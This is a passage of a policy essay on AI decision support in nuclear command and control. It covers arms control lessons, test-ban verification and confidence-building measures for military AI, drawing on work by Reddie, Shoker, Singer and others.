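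In the European Leadership Network commentary *Play to prevent*, Peter Rautenbach proposes experimental wargames to measure this but reports no results from any. The treatment would be a decision-support system, software that sorts information or proposes options for a human decision-maker. Rautenbach thinks the debate focuses too much on "killer robots" and too little on subtler changes, such as more confidence in predictions or less time to decide. One example is Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of targets in Gaza. According to six unnamed intelligence officers, human checks sometimes took as little as 20 seconds, though their account remains largely unverified.

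A few experiments with people come close to testing trust in one's own side's AI. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran randomised crisis games for players with at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes how the organisers varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. The games therefore tested fear of a rival's AI rather than trust in one's own. In the part of the Taiwan Strait game played by people, Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that a new AI-enabled weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and found no effect on the teams' choices. It would be worrying if experts gave so little weight to a system's accuracy, but with only 48 teams the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

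The most direct evidence, which is more encouraging, comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). It compares a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and finds the military group better calibrated in its views of AI and less prone to automation bias. It describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. As with wargames, the result may depend on who takes part, since people at a military academy are not the senior commanders who would advise a president in a nuclear crisis. The article also warns that if an organisation's procedures direct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, even careful staff will make mistakes, and training individuals would not remove this danger.

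### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. Satellites and radars monitor for launches. Analysts combine the data to assess what is happening, officers present options to the leader, and communications links carry any order to the forces. A state could use AI at each of these steps.

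In early warning, software could search satellite and radar data faster than people can. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* notes that this could give leaders more time, and NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, lists greater confidence in warnings among the possible gains. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train or test such a system. In data fusion, which merges reports from many sources, a fluent summary could hide that it rests entirely on one doubtful sensor. A system that generates options could narrow a leader's choices before the leader sees them. Software might also reroute messages around damaged communication links, but it would give an attacker something new to corrupt.

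In *The AI-DOD Standoff and the Future of Autonomous Weapons at the Pentagon*, a 2026 episode of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab's podcast, Reddie sets out a rough scale for military uses of AI in general. The mildest uses are logistics, maintenance and sorting surveillance data. If supplies arrive three days late, Reddie says, "I get yelled at, but nobody's going to die." Systems that propose courses of action come next, followed by those that help select targets. The scale ends with weapons that apply force without a human decision, such as small drones in Ukraine that identify a tank and drop explosives on it.

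This scale works less well for nuclear command. Reddie puts data fusion at the mild end, where it belongs for most military purposes. But in NC3, data fusion could be used to warn a president that missiles are on the way. A mistake there could do far more harm than a small drone can, even though a human still makes the final decision.

Reddie also describes how a language model is often added as a layer on top of older software. A targeting officer asks the model a question, the model queries a targeting system, and that system draws on sensors and databases. Any of these connections can fail, for instance if the model misinterprets the question or retrieves the wrong record. Reddie notes that researchers concentrate on automation bias and pay less attention to these failures. Small error rates add up across the steps. If four steps each work 99% of the time and fail independently, the whole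 chain works about 96% of the time, which would mean roughly 40 errors in every 1,000 targets.

Sarah Shoker, a researcher at the lab who previously led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Reddie that decision support is the more immediate danger from language models. Shoker considered Anthropic's and OpenAI's red lines against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans insufficient because they don't cover decision support. Shoker cited reports that US forces in the 2026 war with Iran could select 1,000 targets a day with AI assistance. One person reviewing that many around the clock would have 86 seconds for each. Shoker also cited a US strike on a girls' school, which a newspaper investigation had attributed to an outdated database. Neither Shoker nor Reddie knew exactly what the language model had contributed to targeting, so the strike is clearer evidence of the danger of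 bad data and hurried checking than of a fault in the model.

### Firebreaks and the case against alarm

Firebreaks, a project of the Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, looks for ways to prevent the worst of these failures. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funds it. According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, policy has so far focused on keeping a "human in the loop". In 2024 the US Congress affirmed that AI must not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions. The partners call this necessary but insufficient, because it cannot prevent every kind of accident. For example, a president who acts on a false warning still meets the requirement.

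The partners plan to draw up a list of specific policies, test them for the United States through tabletop exercises and other feedback, and then ask experts on other nuclear powers whether the policies would work there. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests one candidate, automated barriers in command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation, along with regular reporting and independent audits. The project does not appear to have published its list or any test results yet. The tabletop exercises will be exploratory in Goldblum and Reddie's sense, so they could show that a rule is unworkable but not measure whether it makes escalation less likely.

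The lab has a related project with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The project, announced in October 2025, aims to map how AI may develop in China and the United States and what escalation risks could follow (Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, 2025). It too seems to have produced no public findings yet.

Peter W. Singer, a widely read author on military affairs, thinks much of this attention is misplaced. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, because leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not give up their most important decision. Armed forces want AI for fast conventional fighting against moving targets, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests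 for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Singer thinks the real danger is that humans will go to war because of an AI arms race, misperceptions fuelled by AI, or weapons that leave them little time to think.

Singer makes a strong case against fears of delegated launch, an outcome that Panda, Reddie and the Firebreaks partners are not predicting. Singer also doubts that leaders would follow a machine's advice against their own judgment, but automation bias shapes that judgment itself, a concern that overlaps considerably with Singer's own worry about misperception. More optimistically, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that awareness of AI's risks could make decision-makers more careful about where they use it, though it describes the evidence either way as nascent at best.

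The practical disagreement is over priorities. Singer would regulate hypersonic missiles before worrying about AI in the launch decision, because these missiles could cut a leader's time to respond from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Singer's position is in tension with Reddie's earlier scepticism about such missiles.

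## What nuclear treaties and the test ban suggest for governing AI

Reddie set out that scepticism in January 2020, weeks after Russia deployed its first nuclear-capable hypersonic missile. Reddie (2020) predicts in *Hypersonic Missiles* that such missiles will have a "minimal to nil" effect on the nuclear balance. They fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course, which helps them evade missile defences. But the United States designed its defences to stop a few missiles from North Korea or Iran, and Russia could already get through them with ordinary ballistic missiles, so a missile that evades them adds little.

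Reddie also doubts that the United States is losing a hypersonic arms race. Russia and China want hypersonic missiles as a hedge against better American defences, while the United States faces no comparable defences and gains little by matching their missiles. Tracy (2021), in *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race*, finds on technical grounds that the missiles offer few meaningful advantages over existing ones. But Scientific American's *The Physics and Hype of Hypersonic Weapons*, which Tracy co-wrote, adds that widespread belief in a revolutionary weapon has driven an arms race and raised the chance of conflict. Reddie's argument gives governments good reasons to stay calm, but it does not address the risk that this belief will lead them to race anyway.

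Reddie makes two exceptions. Hypersonic missiles deployed in a regional conflict could cause accidental escalation, and an adversary might mistake a conventional one for a nuclear one. The article does not discuss warning time, which is the basis of Singer's case for regulating these missiles, so Reddie and Singer disagree less directly than their conclusions suggest.

### Why rivals limit their own weapons

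Reddie's 2019 doctoral dissertation, *Governing Insecurity*, examines why agreements on military technology differ so much in design, and why states comply with some and not others. It uses a new dataset of arms control agreements to study four features: type, membership, how the parties verify compliance, and whether the agreement has an expiry date.

In *Nuclear Risk in an Era of Strategic Competition*, a later set of lecture slides, Reddie asks why states that arm each other's enemies and steal each other's secrets would agree to give up useful weapons. He answers that strategic benefit matters more than moral concern. A limit that strengthens strategic stability makes both sides safer. States also practise "competitive arms control", in which they negotiate limits that favour themselves and may develop a weapon partly to trade it away.

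Reddie calls this good news, presumably because rivals can then reach agreements without liking or trusting each other. It also means an agreement may end when one side stops seeing the benefit. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that by August Moscow had offered to keep the limits, but Washington wanted a better deal that included China.

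Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks but* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Reddie is a little more hopeful in his slides, because the gap is narrowing and China may want to negotiate away some American capabilities.

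The slides also predict that future arms control may include nuclear limits without verification. Each side could then check the other's compliance only with its own satellites and spies. The reported handshake agreement would have been a short-lived example.

### What inspectors can count

Nuclear limits worked partly because missiles, submarines and bombers are large, expensive and few. Satellites can photograph silos, and inspectors can check what they find against a list the other side supplied. New START could cover Russia's first hypersonic weapon because the weapon rides on a ballistic missile that the treaty already counted.

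An AI model is a file that its owner can copy to another building in hours without any satellite detecting it. Proposals for monitoring AI therefore tend to focus on the chips needed to train and run models. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, expect hardware controls to fall short, because better algorithms, openly available models and cheap online access all let users do more with fewer chips of their own. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic about AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, and thinks that with enough preparation, verifying it need be no harder than problems that nuclear inspectors have already managed. These positions are compatible, because counting chips might reveal a huge training run but not what an army does with a model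 it already has.

Inspectors also need to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. Nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses, but it leaves physical evidence. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons typically need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. A language model has no equivalent threshold. The same model can summarise maintenance reports or suggest targets, and a state can switch between these uses by changing the model's instructions.

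The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer but discouraging precedent. It bans weapons but allows peaceful research on the same organisms, and it has no formal inspection process. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Shoker and colleagues wrongly list the convention among treaties with third-party verification. The mistake matters because the convention is one of the best examples of what can go wrong without such verification.

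Private ownership of AI also makes verification harder. *Who Watches?*, an analysis by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, finds that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in two-party agreements. This can work when each government owns the weapons on its territory, but the most advanced AI models belong mostly to companies, which would have to open their trade secrets to a foreign power. The centre suggests that governments start by overseeing their own laboratories while they build an international inspectorate. Each government would then know more about its own companies, but a rival would still have to trust that government's account of the results.

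Many arms control agreements, however, have no inspectors. In a related study of 128 treaties signed between 1817 and 2021, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that 40% of the weapons regulated had no oversight. Reddie's definition of arms control also does not require verification. It would be useful to know whether states break unverified agreements more often, but a simple comparison could mislead because states probably insist on inspections where they most expect cheating. Verified treaties might therefore have more violations even if inspections deter cheating.

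### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear test explosions, however small. According to the Arms Control Association, 187 states have signed it. It has not entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, as Scientific American's *Resuming U.S. Nuclear Tests Is Reckless and Dangerous, One Expert Says* notes. For now, voluntary moratoriums hold testing back. According to Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, the American and Russian moratoriums date from 1992, and China stopped testing in 1996. North Korea last tested in 2017.

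The treaty's monitoring network was built anyway and has more than 300 stations around the world. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake makes two blocks of rock slide past each other, so they produce different mixtures of seismic waves. The waves' arrival times at several stations give the location. Other stations record sound waves in the oceans and low-frequency sound in the air. Seismometers cannot distinguish a nuclear blast from a chemical one of the same size, so the network also samples the air for radioactive gases and particles.

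Seismologists estimate an explosion's size from its magnitude. One common formula for tests in hard rock is:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A 150-kiloton nuclear test has a magnitude of about 6.1 and a one-kiloton test about 4.5, and both are easy to detect. But a tester can muffle the blast by setting it off in a large underground chamber, a technique called decoupling. Under the best conditions, this cuts the seismic signal about seventyfold, or 1.85 units of magnitude. The one-kiloton test would then register at about 2.6, in the range between magnitudes 2 and 3 where the Earth produces more than a million tremors a year.

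This is currently in dispute. The US government has concluded that China carried out a decoupled test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. In September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect such tests. The instruments included seismometers, accelerometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and samplers for chemicals and radioactive tracers (NNSA 2026). Because the researchers knew exactly what they had detonated, they could check their models against the readings.

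Even smaller experiments may produce no usable signal. The treaty allows "subcritical" experiments, in which a nuclear chain reaction cannot sustain itself. A slightly larger experiment is banned but may release less energy than the ordinary explosives that set it off. In October 2025 Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, called accusations that Russia and China had run such experiments "unsubstantiated and highly-debatable". The association's statement, *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks*, argues that short-notice inspections would address the concern better than new tests. The treaty allows such inspections only once it is in force.

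Kimball was responding to Trump, who had announced on October 30, 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon said this did not mean explosive tests (McKenzie 2025, *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*). Two weeks after the announcement, the United States cast the only vote against a United Nations resolution calling for the treaty to enter into force, according to FCNL (2025), a Quaker lobbying group. Reddie, a fellow of Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center, does not appear to have written about the renewed debate over testing.

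An older dispute, over a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, is more useful for thinking about AI. The treaty was stuck in the US Senate during the Reagan administration amid accusations of Soviet cheating, as Michael Krepon recounts in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. Part of the problem was that rock under the main Soviet site carried seismic waves better than rock in Nevada, so a blast of the same size registered roughly 0.35 magnitude units higher. By the formula above, anyone who ignored the difference would overestimate the yield of a Soviet test almost threefold. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured one explosion at each country's test site with instruments close to the blast. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

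Rivals could calibrate AI tests in a similar way, by examining the same model and comparing results. But a model, unlike rock, can change between measurements, because a developer can retrain it the day after a test. A tester may also miss a dangerous ability by not asking the right question. AI evaluations could give rivals a shared method and vocabulary long before they could show that anyone was complying with a limit.

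### Confidence-building measures for AI

Reddie's proposals for AI mostly concern steps short of a treaty, such as confidence-building measures, which lower the risk that one state will misread another. Cold War examples include hotlines and advance notice of military exercises. In 2021, CNAS, a Washington think tank, suggested such measures for military AI, while calling fears of an "AI arms race" overblown. The 2023 report by Shoker and colleagues, which came out of a workshop the Berkeley lab held with OpenAI, covers foundation models, large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

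If an AI-guided drone struck a ship by mistake, a hotline would let the drone's owner say quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. The explanation would be easier to believe if the owner had already shared reports of similar incidents or published a "system card" describing the system's known faults. Watermarks and records of where content came from could help expose a fake video of a leader declaring war. Joint exercises, including red teaming (trying to make a model do harm), would give officials practice before a crisis. Developers could also share tests and lists of dangerous requests that their models should refuse.

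Shoker and colleagues illustrate the danger with Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged that it was civilian, but kept quiet because he trusted the cruiser's Aegis combat system over his own judgment. The report attributes the initial mistake to Aegis, but the US Navy's investigation found that the system had worked as designed and that the crew had misread its data. Either way, it is a case of misplaced trust in a machine, though a hotline could hardly have helped in the few minutes available.

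The report describes weaknesses in its own proposals. There is no agreed definition of an AI "incident". Simple image compression can remove some watermarks. Outsiders often cannot check a system card, and a military has reasons to exaggerate or understate what its models can do.

To address this last weakness, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) propose in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that states exchange red-teaming and evaluation results, much as Cold War rivals exchanged data on missiles. Rivals could see how a model behaves without learning how its developers built it. The exercises could be private and bilateral at first, and states that came to trust each other could later share the prompts they use. They concede that human testers see only part of what a large model can do.

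It also argues that a state which had disclosed a flaw in advance would be more credible if it later blamed an accident on that flaw. This is probably true of honest states, but disclosure would also give a dishonest state an excuse for a deliberate attack. Rivals can also exploit a flaw they know about, so militaries will be far more willing to disclose flaws they have already fixed, which are less useful for explaining the next accident.

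The Berkeley lab has contributed to testing and standards mainly through these proposals. It does not appear to have published its own risk-management standard or red-team results. The widely cited Berkeley standards profile for general-purpose AI came mainly from the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Reddie is affiliated with that centre, according to IGCC, but is not an author of the profile. Shoker and colleagues raise the possibility that adversaries could develop basic safety tests together, citing *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) among others.

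### Can voluntary measures restrain a rival?

States have so far adopted general principles more readily than the specific measures in the workshop report. In February 2023 the United States issued a legally non-binding political declaration on responsible military AI, which more than 50 states have since endorsed, though not China or Russia. In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI and reopen military talks. A year later they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they provided no way to verify this.

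One objection to voluntary measures is that a rival can ignore them whenever they become inconvenient. Shoker and colleagues themselves note that the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defense secretary after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Some researchers thought Chinese officers saw such contacts as a disadvantage, and another thought nobody wanted to take the blame for passing on bad news, problems that a hotline does not solve.

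The 2024 article counters that some exchanges survive even very bad relations. Russia, for example, kept notifying the United States of missile launches after it invaded Ukraine. This is weak evidence that voluntary measures would survive, because a formal 1988 agreement requires the notifications. Russia probably kept sending them because it gives up little by doing so and they reduce the chance that Washington will mistake a test launch for an attack.

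A formal treaty does not guarantee compliance either, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Compliance depends more on whether a state still benefits from it when it doubts that its rival will comply. Reporting a drone malfunction over a hotline lowers a state's own risk of retaliation, whatever its rival does in the next crisis. But a state that keeps AI out of its targeting systems may fight at a disadvantage if its rival uses it. Voluntary measures are a reasonable way to get cooperation like incident reporting. For limits like those on AI targeting, states would want verification, and nobody yet knows how to verify which software an army is using.
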